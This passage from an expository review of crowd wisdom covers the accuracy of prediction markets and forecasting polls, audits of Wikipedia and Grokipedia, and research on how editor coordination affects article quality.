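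A fall in average ratings over time could come from early fans, fake reviews or later raters who enjoy disagreeing. Li and Hitt's evidence on prolific authors favours the first explanation, but such authors may differ in other ways, such as having publishers who promote their books more heavily. Similar ratings from friends are also hard to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues point out, people in the same group may share the same tastes.

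Sudden changes to a site's rules can substitute for random assignment, as in the studies by Di Lizia and by Chen and colleagues. Comparing players just below and just above the three-hour threshold makes it unlikely that different tastes explain the jump in reviews. But the comparison applies only to players near that threshold, and it doesn't show what people who never bought the game would have thought of it.

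## The record of forecasting platforms and prediction markets

For years, forecasting platforms have collected questions whose answers eventually become known, such as what inflation will be next month or who will win next year's election. Their crowd estimates can therefore be checked, unlike the averages on a rating site, which have no true score to compare against. Users choose which questions to answer and usually see the current crowd estimate first, so the platforms' records show how accurate a crowd can be when its members are neither independent nor a representative sample.

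### How a price becomes a probability

In a *prediction market*, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose a contract costs 62 cents. Someone who thinks the event has a 70 per cent chance expects to gain 8 cents by buying it, and someone who thinks it has a 50 per cent chance expects to gain 12 cents by selling. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and people read the price as the crowd's probability, here 62 per cent. Two major markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, use real money, while Manifold uses play money.

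In a prediction market, self-selection can correct mistakes. People who agree with the price have no reason to trade, but a price that is too low attracts buyers who know it should be higher. Self-selection can preserve mistakes on a rating site, where a low average puts off the customers who might raise it.

A market can avoid a cascade even when everyone sees the price. In the cascade model described earlier, private signals are right two times in three, and after two choices of A the third person picks A whatever their own signal. If people instead trade contracts that pay $1 when A is correct, two A signals make the odds 4 to 1 and the price 80 cents. A third person with a B signal puts A's chance at 67 per cent and sells, while one with an A signal puts it at 89 per cent and buys. Later traders can infer the signal from each trade, so they keep learning. Real traders face fees and a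 gap between buying and selling prices, so they may not trade on small pieces of information.

A market's price can differ from its traders' average belief, as the economist Charles Manski showed in 2006 (cited in Le, 2026, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*). Suppose 60 of 100 traders think an event has a 65 per cent chance, the other 40 think it has a 5 per cent chance, and each stakes the same sum. At 60 cents, the buyers' money pays for exactly as many contracts as the sellers' money covers, so the price settles there, even though the average belief is only 41 per cent.

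Many markets match buyers with sellers directly, in a *continuous double auction*, which works poorly when few people are trading. Others use a *logarithmic market scoring rule*, under which the operator always offers a price:

price of yes = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

Here y and n are the numbers of yes and no contracts sold so far, and b determines how much trading it takes to move the price. With b = 100, a market that opens at 50 cents moves to 62 after someone buys 50 yes contracts, which cost about $28 in total. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared the two designs and found the scoring rule more accurate, especially on questions with little activity.

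A *forecasting poll* asks people for probabilities directly. On Metaculus, the best-known public example, users enter a forecast, revise it when they like and explain their reasoning in comments. The site combines the forecasts into a time-weighted "Community Prediction", according to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*. Nobody stakes money, though users compete for cash prizes, medals and places on leaderboards. Poll users can copy the crowd's forecast and get the crowd's score, whereas people who accept the current price in a market earn nothing. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August 2026.

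### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The score rewards honesty. If someone believes the chance is q but reports p, their expected score is

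(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q.

Over many forecasts, the average splits into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate calibration error and resolution, an evaluator groups forecasts that gave the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each group's stated probability and how often its events occurred. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus that frequency, and it depends only on the questions.

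*Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) compares two forecasters of games in a sports league. The first gives every team a 50 per cent chance of winning each game, which is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. The second names each winner with complete certainty and is wrong in 1 per cent of games.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
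| 50% for every team | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Certain win or loss, wrong in 1% of games | 0.0001 | 0.2401 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The second forecaster is slightly worse calibrated and far more useful.

### The Good Judgment Project

People on today's platforms choose between markets and polls as well as between questions, so it is hard to tell whether accurate forecasts are due to the method or its users. The best experiments on this are more than a decade old. *Research summary prediction polling* recounts that in 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government agency, started a programme in which teams of researchers competed to improve intelligence forecasts. One team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and randomly assigned them to different forecasting methods until the tournament ended in 2015.

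Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported the project's first two years in 2014. Some volunteers forecast alone, some saw the crowd's forecasts but could not discuss them, and others worked in online teams that shared information and argued about it. The teams were more accurate than people working alone, and a short course in probability also helped. The project then put the top 2 per cent of forecasters from the first year, whom it called *superforecasters*, into their own teams, which did better still. Because the superforecasters were selected rather than randomly assigned, that last comparison mixes the effect of elite teamwork with their individual skill.

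In 2017, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared markets with polls, using more than 2,400 participants and 261 questions. Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll forecasts. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then corrected the result's calibration. According to a first-hand account in Scientific American, based on about half a million predictions on almost 300 questions, the polls had 10 to 20 per cent less error than the markets. Which method was more accurate therefore depended on how the researchers combined the poll forecasts. In a market, people who bet more have more influence, including successful traders with winnings to reinvest, whereas a poll's organiser has to add such weights.

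According to the same account, about twenty questions were enough to help identify better forecasters. *Crowd Prediction Systems* found that markets and polls were equally good at identifying them, and recommends small, select crowds. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, still argues for such crowds. In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, its data scientist Karvetski reports that its panel of superforecasters outperformed Polymarket on central bank decisions, though the company has an obvious interest in that result.

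### A million resolved questions

In 2026, Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University published a much broader test in *PNAS*. They collected about a million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering twelve fields and horizons from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, quotes their main result, that events given a p per cent probability happened about p per cent of the time. This held on all four platforms.

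An Israeli news report in Russian, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), gives the exact number of forecasts as 1,014,122 over ten years. It also reports that calibration was already good a quarter of the way through a contract's life. After that, forecasts grew more accurate mainly because their resolution improved, meaning that participants got better at telling events that would happen from events that wouldn't.

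According to the same report, the platforms systematically overestimated the chances of events connected with military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the chances of those connected with elections. Such opposite errors can cancel out when forecasts from different fields are pooled. If half of all 70 per cent forecasts concern events that happen 80 per cent of the time, and the other half concern events that happen 60 per cent of the time, these forecasts look perfectly calibrated as a group, although each is off by 10 percentage points.

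Decker's objection applies to the study's main result, because calibration does not show that the platforms improved on what people could have predicted anyway. His own comparisons suggest that they do. The markets consistently had better Brier scores than the alternatives he tried, including Uppsala University's forecast of combat deaths. The only exception was sports betting markets, which are themselves prediction markets. But he cannot show that people would otherwise have relied on those alternatives, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

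### What a 70-cent price means

Le measured calibration in more detail using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each field and period before the outcome, he estimated how prices should be stretched or shrunk to match reality. Leaving aside a separate correction for prices that are too high or too low overall, the relation is

actual odds = (odds implied by the price)^b

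If b is 1, prices are calibrated. If b is above 1, they are too close to 50 cents, so favourites are too cheap and long shots too expensive. If b is below 1, prices are too extreme. The table gives his estimates of b for Kalshi.

| Field | Last hour | 1–2 days before | 2–7 days before | More than a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
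| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

A price of 70 cents implies odds of 7 to 3. Two to seven days before a political outcome, b is 1.83, and raising the odds to that power gives about 4.7 to 1, or a chance of roughly 83 per cent. In the last hour of a weather market, the same price corresponds to a chance of about 64 per cent.

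The political result is the most solid, because political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 cents, with an average b of 1.45. Many of the finer differences are less certain. Contracts on the same event succeed or fail together, and when Le allowed for this, his standard errors became about 50 times as large as if every trade were independent. About half of the variation in his detailed estimates then looked like noise. The million questions in the *PNAS* study are not all independent either, so its results need the same caution.

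Le's long-range prices are mostly too close to 50 cents, while the *PNAS* study found good calibration a quarter of the way through contracts' lives. The two results are compatible if many contracts are short. A one-day contract has only 18 hours left at that point, whereas the last column of the table covers only prices from more than a month ahead. The two studies also describe errors differently. If most of the conflicts people bet on never happen, prices that are too close to 50 cents will mostly be too high, which may partly explain the overestimates in that field.

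Le's figures also give a real example of Decker's point. Politics had by far the worst calibration error of the six fields, at 0.024, while the error for sports rounded to zero. Yet politics had the best Brier score, 0.119 against 0.185 for sports, because its resolution was more than twice as high. The uncertainty term was nearly the same for both, so easier base rates do not explain the difference. Correcting political prices for their known bias would have improved the forecasts further.

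### A crowd or an informed minority

These records show how accurate prices are, but they don't identify whose knowledge the prices reflect. In *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?*, a working paper from April 2026, Roberto Gomez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung argue that most of this knowledge comes from very few people. According to the Jerusalem Post, their sample covered 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, 98,906 events and $13.76 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025.

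Profit alone is a poor guide to skill, since one large lucky bet can make an ignorant trader rich. LeCompte explains in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the researchers therefore compared the direction of each account's trades with random directions. For example, a trader who makes 100 bets of $10 at even odds and wins 60 earns a profit of $200. A trader who chose sides by flipping a coin would do that well less than 3 per cent of the time. Someone who wins a single $10,000 bet at even odds earns far more, but would do as well half the time by flipping a coin.

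By this test, about 3.1 per cent of accounts were skilled. These accounts and the *market makers* (the 0.1 per cent of accounts that continually offer both to buy and to sell) together took more than 30 per cent of the profits. The Jerusalem Post reports that roughly 3 per cent of traders accounted for most *price discovery*, the movement of prices towards the correct outcome, and tended to react first to new information. ForkLog reports that only 12 per cent of the most profitable accounts were skilled, and that about 60 per cent of the lucky winners later began to lose money.

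With enough accounts, some can still pass such a test by luck. If all 1.72 million had made 100 coin-toss bets, about 49,000 would have won at least 60 of them. Later results are therefore better evidence. LeCompte reports that 44 per cent of the skilled traders remained skilled in data that the researchers had not used to identify them. That is less than half, but far more than luck would produce.

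Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, are more doubtful about skill. They studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1 per cent of winning users took 76.5 per cent of the profits. Performance persisted only modestly from month to month, and they warn that even this may result from sample selection. Successful traders mostly posted offers and waited for others to accept them, while unsuccessful ones accepted the available price. Some of the winners' profit may therefore come from waiting for a better price rather than from knowing more about the world.

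ForkLog also reports that Gomez-Cram and his colleagues flagged 1,950 accounts for possible insider trading because they traded just before significant events. Insider trading makes the price more accurate, but not by combining many opinions. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts closely and think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits.

In City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, Gomez-Cram contrasts the wisdom of an informed minority with that of the crowd. But that minority is 3.1 per cent of 1.72 million accounts, or more than 50,000. Even if some people hold several accounts, the group is far larger than the 787 competitors whose guesses Galton averaged, and Surowiecki never required everyone in a crowd to be well informed. Even a group that large may not have diverse information,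 however. If 50,000 traders react to the same news and their errors have a correlation of 0.05, their average is no more accurate than that of 20 independent people.

The uninformed majority may also be necessary because informed traders profit from their losses, which gives the informed a reason to do research and reveal what they know by trading. Apart from fees, one trader's gain is another's loss, and ForkLog reports that 67 per cent of participants lost money. In the experiment by Kuroda and colleagues, people who expected to do better alone left the majority vote, which then lacked their knowledge. A market gives such people a reason to join. If the uninformed traders left, the informed would have only each other to bet against, and some would probably stop.

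Records of past trades cannot show what the price would have been without the traders who lost money. Their losses are also not the only possible incentive for others to forecast, as the volunteers of the Good Judgment Project and Metaculus demonstrate. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, Servan-Schreiber (2026), who has made his living from prediction markets for 25 years, rejects the claim that they need real money and cites an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago.

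### Whether more money helps

If traders' losses pay for accuracy, markets with more money in them should be more accurate. But popular questions may be easier or harder to forecast than others, so simply comparing large and small markets could mislead. Decker therefore looked for money that reached markets by chance. Suppose two Polymarket users bet on opposite sides of an evenly matched election, and one also trades on New York's weather while the other trades on basketball. The winner will probably spend some of the winnings on their usual market, so luck in the election determines whether extra money goes to weather or basketball. Decker found that such windfalls had no short-run effect on prices and therefore none on accuracy. He does not rule out that the prospect of a bigger market leads people to invest in better forecasts.

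Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) examined 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts on potentially useful subjects. Higher trading volume was associated with higher accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more, roughly a quarter of the sample. The author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, suggests that popular questions may attract less-informed traders at first and that experts take time to arrive.

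People also choose what to bet on, and they seldom choose subjects of public importance. About 90 per cent of Kalshi's trading volume is on sports, and more than 80 per cent of Polymarket's is on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Kalshi's weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations averaged only $8,000 each.

### Flu and measles

Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, tested what happens when few knowledgeable people take part. They studied 16 Polymarket markets, from January to May 2026, on the cumulative rate of flu hospitalisations in the United States. They compared the market prices with forecasts from FluSight, a programme in which research groups send weekly flu forecasts to the CDC, which combines them into one. Polymarket's forecasts ranked in the bottom quarter of the individual FluSight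 models, and the combined FluSight forecast beat Polymarket's on every measure.

A less accurate forecast can still improve a combination if its errors are different, as Davis-Stober and colleagues showed for individual judges. Dudley and Magdaleno therefore mixed the two:

combined forecast = α × FluSight forecast + (1 − α) × market forecast

They searched for the α that gave the best result. The best α was exactly 1 under both the Brier score and a score based on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, so the best mixture ignored the market. Under a third measure, the best mixture gave the market a weight of 0.18, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

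No collection of expert forecasts existed for measles, so the researchers compared the market with an ARIMA model, a standard statistical method that projects a series from its past values. The model beat the market every month from January to April 2026, and its average logarithmic score was about 34 per cent better. Traders could see the same case counts and could also look up other information.

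Some of the traders' errors could be spotted without medical knowledge. A cumulative total cannot fall, yet prices in the first flu market implied a combined probability of 7.84 per cent for totals below the number already reported. The figure fell to about 1 per cent a few weeks later but never reached zero. Traders may not have noticed the error, or they may have had too little reason to correct it. To earn 1 cent by betting against an impossible outcome, a trader must tie up 99 cents until the market closes.

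Dudley and Magdaleno attribute the poor results partly to the traders' lack of epidemiological expertise, which they did not measure. The markets were also tiny, with $15,000 to $25,000 of trading in an average week, compared with about $3.7 billion in total on the 2024 presidential election. Experts have little to gain from joining a small market, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

The researchers argue that their method favoured the market because it averaged the market's scores over its whole life, including late prices that reflected newer data than the models had. But the average also includes the earliest prices, which would count against any market that opened before the models made their forecasts. The study covers one platform, two diseases and less than a full year of flu markets, so it cannot show that prediction markets always fail at forecasting epidemics.

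Publicity can draw money into a prediction market, but that doesn't show whether the resulting price is accurate. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic that year at 19 per cent. According to Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*, the price later fell to 5 per cent as the shock of the news passed. The fall could mean that the first traders overreacted, or that later ones had learned more about the outbreak.

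## How accurate Wikipedia is: comparisons with expert sources

Someone who knows the subject has to read an encyclopedia article to find its mistakes, whereas a forecast can be checked against what happened. Wikipedia is a hard test for a crowd because it breaks most of the usual conditions for accurate group estimates. Its editors choose themselves and their subjects, and they all see what earlier editors wrote. Their errors also don't cancel out, because prose can't be averaged. As in the laboratory chains of edits, an error stays until someone notices it and changes it.

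### Forty-two pairs of science articles

People still often cite a comparison of Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica that the journalist Jim Giles published in *Nature* in December 2005. The journal's news staff chose subjects from many scientific disciplines and sent experts 50 pairs of entries, each pair containing one entry from each encyclopedia's website. Each expert reviewed one pair without knowing which entry came from which encyclopedia. The staff received 42 usable reviews and counted the factual errors, important omissions and misleading statements that the experts reported.

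Reviewers found 162 errors in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per entry in Wikipedia and three in Britannica. Only eight were serious, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept, with four in each encyclopedia. The entry on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev had the most errors, 19 in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica, and accounts for 11 of the 39 errors between the two totals. Several reviewers also found the Wikipedia entries they reviewed badly organised, but the count didn't include problems of style.

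When *Nature* surveyed more than 1,000 scientists who had published in the journal, fewer than 10 per cent helped to update Wikipedia.

Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) demanded a retraction. The company complained that some of the texts came from its yearbook or its encyclopedia for students. One reviewer had seen only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and the journal had counted as omissions points that the rest of the article covered. For the aldol reaction, a chemical process, the journal's staff had joined passages from two articles with linking text of their own. They had also accepted the reviewers' claims without checking them, including a "correction" to the name of the Italian town of Crotone, which Britannica had spelled correctly. The company also objected to the claim that Wikipedia "comes close", although it had a third more errors.

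*Nature* (2006) refused to retract. It replied that it had meant to compare what the two websites offered and had used excerpts from both. It argued that any mistakes by reviewers should have affected both totals equally, because the reviewers did not know the source of either text. In a longer reply, the journal conceded that the joined text on the aldol reaction might have confused its reviewer, but maintained that two of the four faults found there were clear factual errors.

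Such mistakes could affect both encyclopedias, as they did with Mendeleev's birth order. The reviewer believed that Mendeleev was the 13th child in his family, and marked Wikipedia wrong for calling him the 14th and Britannica wrong for calling him the 17th. Britannica later argued that he might have been the 13th or the 14th, so Wikipedia may have been right.

Hiding the source from reviewers keeps their carelessness or prejudice from favoring one encyclopedia, but it doesn't protect against an unlucky choice of excerpts. Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 errors attributed to it, so at least 62 would remain even if all its objections were right. Comparing that figure with Wikipedia's 162 would be unfair, because nobody had checked Wikipedia's list as thoroughly. The study is good evidence that Wikipedia's science entries were in the same range of accuracy as Britannica's in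 2005, but weak evidence about the exact size of the gap.

### Drugs: few errors, many gaps

Medical researchers have usually compared Wikipedia with a reference work instead of asking experts to judge it. *Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* checked German articles on 100 drugs that medical students learn about against standard pharmacology textbooks. Wikipedia's information agreed with the textbooks 99.7 per cent of the time but covered only 83.8 per cent of what they contained. Coverage was best for what a drug treats (91.3 per cent) and worst for how the body absorbs and removes it (68.0 per cent). The English articles gave similar results. This method would count a mistake in Wikipedia as correct if the same mistake appeared in the textbooks.

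An earlier study by Clauson and colleagues looked up answers to a set of drug questions in Wikipedia and in Medscape, a professional reference. According to *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion*, the study found answers to 82.5 per cent of them in Medscape and 40 per cent in Wikipedia. Wikipedia's articles had few factual errors but often left out doses, drug interactions and reasons not to take a drug. Some of these gaps were deliberate. Wikipedia's style manual discourages editors from giving doses, partly because someone could tamper with the figure and seriously harm a reader. *Social Media*, a review of medical uses of such sites, adds that Wikipedia's drug entries improved over 90 days.

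The pattern may reflect how people edit, since a reader who knows the subject will notice a false sentence but has to think about what the article should contain to notice a missing one.

### Political slant and the number of revisions

For contested subjects, there may be no correct text to compare Wikipedia with. Greenstein and Zhu (2018) avoided this problem in *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* by comparing the wording of Wikipedia and Britannica on the same topics. They matched 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics from June 2012 and searched them for 1,000 phrases that one party favours more than the other, such as "death tax" for the estate tax.

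An article's *slant* is below zero if its phrases lean Democratic and above zero if they lean Republican. Its political *bias*, as the term is used here, is the distance of its slant from zero. If one article has a slant of −0.3 and another has +0.3, their average slant is zero but their average bias is 0.3, and someone who reads only one of them gets a one-sided account.

Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats than Britannica's and were more biased. Much of the difference came from length, since Wikipedia's articles averaged 4,113 words to Britannica's 1,778, and longer articles have room for more partisan phrases. Per word, Wikipedia was slightly less biased.

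Articles with more revisions were more neutral. Doubling the number of revisions was associated with a fall in bias of about 0.01, and doubling the length with a rise of about 0.02. At those rates, an article that doubles in length needs about four times as many revisions to stay equally neutral. Greenstein and Zhu found that the average article's 1,924 revisions were not enough to remove its bias. Only the most heavily revised articles were about as neutral as their Britannica counterparts.

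The study compared different articles at a single date, so it does not prove that revising an article makes it neutral. An earlier study by the same researchers followed Wikipedia over time. According to Wikipedia's article on its ideological bias, this study found that revision did not significantly change the slant of individual articles, and that the average moved towards the centre mainly because newer articles expressed opposing views. If so, a reader would have to read many articles to get a balanced picture, because a single old one would probably still be slanted.

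### Random samples and contradictions

Studies that need a matching article in an expert source leave out most of Wikipedia, which covers far more subjects than any other encyclopedia. In July 2025, the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Sonntagszeitung* examined more than 1,000 articles drawn at random from the German edition. An AI system flagged suspicious passages, the newspaper's archive staff checked them, and an article counted as faulty only if two people were convinced that something in it was wrong (Smallbones and Kolbe, 2025, *How bad (or good) is Wikipedia?*).

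More than a third of the German Wikipedia articles checked had faults. Nieberg (2026), in *How reliable are German Wikipedia articles?*, puts the share at 40 per cent. At least a fifth of the articles contained outdated information, and almost as many contained something that had never been true. One article still gave the number of Levi's shops in 2009, and another gave Indonesian 160 million speakers although the figure had long passed 200 million, according to heise online's *Wikipedia criticized for many errors and outdated information*.

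These figures do not show whether Wikipedia has become more or less accurate since 2005, because the newspaper counted articles with at least one fault, while *Nature* counted faults and found about four in the average science entry. The newspaper also made mistakes, such as wrongly accusing Wikipedia of misplacing the end of the A99 road in Scotland, which it later admitted. In another case, sources disagreed about the birth year of the politician Angelica Balabanoff because she had given several dates.

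An auditor can also find errors without an outside source by looking for places where Wikipedia contradicts itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built an AI system to find such contradictions and ran it on 700 random facts from the English edition. It flagged 44, and human checkers confirmed that 23 of them conflicted with something elsewhere in Wikipedia. That is 3.3 per cent of the 700 facts, with a margin of error that puts the rate between 1.6 and 5.0 per cent. In a typical conflict, from a separate set of examples, a table gave 1492 as the year a French duke received his title, but he was born that year and received the title in 1515.

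The researchers call 3.3 per cent a lower bound because their system may have missed some contradictions. It is not a lower bound on errors, because the sampled fact may be the correct one of the two, and some conflicts come from different definitions. Errors that editors have copied into every relevant article also go uncounted, because they produce no contradiction. Semnani and colleagues report much higher rates for some subjects, including 17.7 per cent for history and 5.6 per cent for mathematics. These rates rest on very few cases and are hard to reconcile with the overall figure, so they are at most a hint that history articles are less consistent.

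Nearly half of the facts that this system flagged were false alarms. A Wikipedia editor had a similar experience when he or she asked ChatGPT 5 to find at least one error in each of a series of featured articles, which Wikipedia's volunteers consider their best. The Signpost (2025), the volunteers' newspaper, reports that the model found real errors but also flagged some things that were not errors.

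### An encyclopedia written by a language model

In October 2025, the company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia generated by its language model Grok rather than written by a crowd. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, promised that it would be far more accurate than Wikipedia. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, found that many articles were almost entirely lifted from Wikipedia, and that the sourcing was poor and error-prone where they differed. Where Grokipedia repeats Wikipedia's text, the two are not independent, so their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

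Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited pages with their Grokipedia counterparts. Many pairs were very similar, but a substantial number differed markedly in style, sources and political leaning.

Studies have reached different conclusions about how well Grokipedia documents its claims. *What did Elon change?* (2025) found many more citations than in Wikipedia, including more to questionable sources and some to conversations with the Grok chatbot. Dolan (2026), in *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources*, reports on a *PNAS* study that found fewer. The two studies may have counted differently, since a long article can have more citations in total but fewer for its length. Grokipedia has also changed, with the average article in one sample shrinking from about 15,500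 words in the first version to 6,500 in the next.

That sample comes from *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which tested neutrality on 1,394 pairs of articles about ministers and other members of governments around the world. Four language models (Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok itself) rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). Across all four, 39 per cent of ratings for Grokipedia and 29.7 per cent of those for Wikipedia were not neutral. Grokipedia was especially favourable to politicians on the economic right, and Wikipedia to socially liberal ones.

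Ratings varied far more between models than between encyclopedias. DeepSeek rated 86.9 per cent of articles neutral and Claude only 25 per cent. All four models rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia, though the gap was small in Grok's ratings. Their instructions defined neutrality according to Wikipedia's own policy, which might have skewed the results, but when Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition for 100 pairs of articles, 86 per cent of the ratings stayed exactly the same. The models' training is a harder problem, because language models are commonly trained on Wikipedia's text. If these four were, their ratings may reflect Wikipedia's idea of a neutral article, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent judges.

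None of these studies repeats *Nature*'s 2005 test, in which experts counted errors without knowing which encyclopedia they were reading. The evidence on slant and sources favours Wikipedia, but researchers have still done little to compare the two encyclopedias for factual accuracy.

### How long errors last

Some researchers have planted errors in Wikipedia to measure how quickly editors remove them, which an audit on a single day cannot show. In 2004, the media scholar Alexander Halavais inserted 13, and editors removed all of them within hours. But he used a single account, so anyone who spotted one false change could look up the others. In *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), the philosopher P. D. Magnus made his false claims harder to link to one another. Editors removed only between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, when the test ended.

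Errors that survive the first few days may last much longer, since many editors concentrate on recent changes. The number of Levi's shops had been out of date for up to 16 years when the German newspaper found it. After the newspaper published its list of faulty articles, volunteers dealt with about a quarter of the problems in two weeks, so they could fix such errors once they knew where to look. But the German edition has about half as many volunteers as in 2008 and about four times as many articles, according to Smallbones and Kolbe.

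Snapshots mostly catch lasting errors like these. If an error survives for ten years, an auditor who checks the article on a random day in that period will certainly find it, but will almost certainly miss an error that lasts only an hour. An audit is therefore poor evidence about brief vandalism, however many people see it.

The harm an error does also depends on how many people read the page. An error that lasts an hour on a page with 10,000 views a day reaches about 400 readers, while one that lasts ten years on a page with two views a day reaches about 7,300. Most comparisons with expert sources concentrate on well-known subjects, because both sources must cover them. Vlahos and colleagues began with 6,846 politicians but found articles in both encyclopedias for only 1,836. Yet the German newspaper calculated that almost 90 per cent of page views go to the 99 per cent of articles that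 are not currently in the public eye.

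## Which contributors and rules produce good articles and notes

Wikipedia's articles vary widely in quality, although the same people could edit almost any of them. Researchers have compared articles to find out whether quality depends on how many people edit an article, how varied they are or how they share the work. Similar questions arise about Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write corrections to misleading posts and other volunteers' ratings determine which ones appear.

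### Many editors or many edits

Arazy, Morgan and Patterson (2006), in *Wisdom of the Crowds*, applied Surowiecki's conditions to Wikipedia by treating an article's editors as the crowd. They report strong evidence that articles improve as this crowd becomes larger and more diverse. Their sample was the 42 science entries that experts had checked for *Nature* a year earlier. Entries edited by more people had fewer errors, according to Ball (2007), in *The more voices, the better the result in Wiki world*. However, Robert and Romero (2017), in *The Influence of Diversity and Experience on the Effects of Crowd Size*, cite the study as evidence that larger crowds did worse, partly because they were more diverse, which is the opposite of what the 2006 abstract reports.

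Forty-two articles are too few to settle the matter. The entry on Mendeleev alone contained more than a tenth of the errors, so a single article could noticeably affect the result.

The number of editors is also hard to separate from the amount of editing. Their correlation was 0.97 and 0.98 in two later samples of Wikipedia articles. An article with 200 editors has usually been edited far more than one with 20, and a small sample cannot show whether it is better because of the extra people or the extra editing.

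Ball describes a study by Dennis Wilkinson and Bernardo Huberman, who found that edits to Wikipedia articles attract more edits, much as early donations attracted more donations on Kickstarter. The articles that Wikipedia's volunteers had chosen as the best had more edits and more editors than others, even after the researchers allowed for popularity. But volunteers review and revise articles before giving them this status, so the selection process may account for some of the extra editing.

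### Planning together or relying on a core

In 2008, Aniket Kittur and Robert Kraut found that extra editors improved an article only if the editors coordinated their work suitably. They measured the quality of each article as a whole and compared two kinds of coordination. In one, editors plan and argue on the *talk page*, a discussion page attached to every article. In the other, a small core of editors does most of the writing, which gives the article a structure that others can fill in without much discussion.

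Discussion improved articles with few editors but made articles with many editors worse. Having a small core of editors do most of the work helped large groups more than small ones. One likely reason is that the number of pairs who might need to talk grows much faster than the number of editors. Five editors form 10 pairs, while 50 form 1,225. If five of those 50 do most of the work and each of the other 45 deals with just one of them, only 55 pairs need to agree.

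Kittur, Lee and Kraut (2009), in *Coordination in Collective Intelligence*, looked at which tasks benefit from more people. An editor can correct a date without consulting anyone, but has to consider the rest of the article when merging two sections. The researchers therefore expected extra editors to improve an article's coverage more than its readability.

They tested this on 20 articles about American rock singers. Articles earned a point for each of ten facts they included, such as the singer's date of birth and record label, and two readers scored their readability on a five-point scale. Articles with more editors tended to cover more. Having a core of editors do most of the work helped large groups write readable articles but did not improve coverage. The sample was tiny and some of the results were marginally significant, but a second analysis, of reviewers' comments on articles, gave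 similar results.

This may explain why reviewers for *Nature* found some Wikipedia entries badly organised even when they contained few errors. It also limits what we can learn about encyclopedias from the laboratory experiments on sequential collaboration, because participants changed a single number or a point on a map and never had to fit their edit into the rest of a text.

Robert and Romero examined 4,317 articles about films and found that crowds benefited from their size when they were diverse and experienced and when few of their members stayed. But their measures of diversity included how unequally people shared the work and how varied their interests were. An article where a few people did most of the work can therefore count as diverse, so their result partly repeats Kittur and Kraut's.

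### Diversity and disagreement

Arazy, Nov and colleagues (2011), in *Information Quality in Wikipedia*, measured variety of knowledge more directly. They randomly sampled 96 articles across six subject areas and asked three senior librarians to judge their accuracy, completeness, objectivity and presentation. The librarians agreed on a score out of seven for each article.

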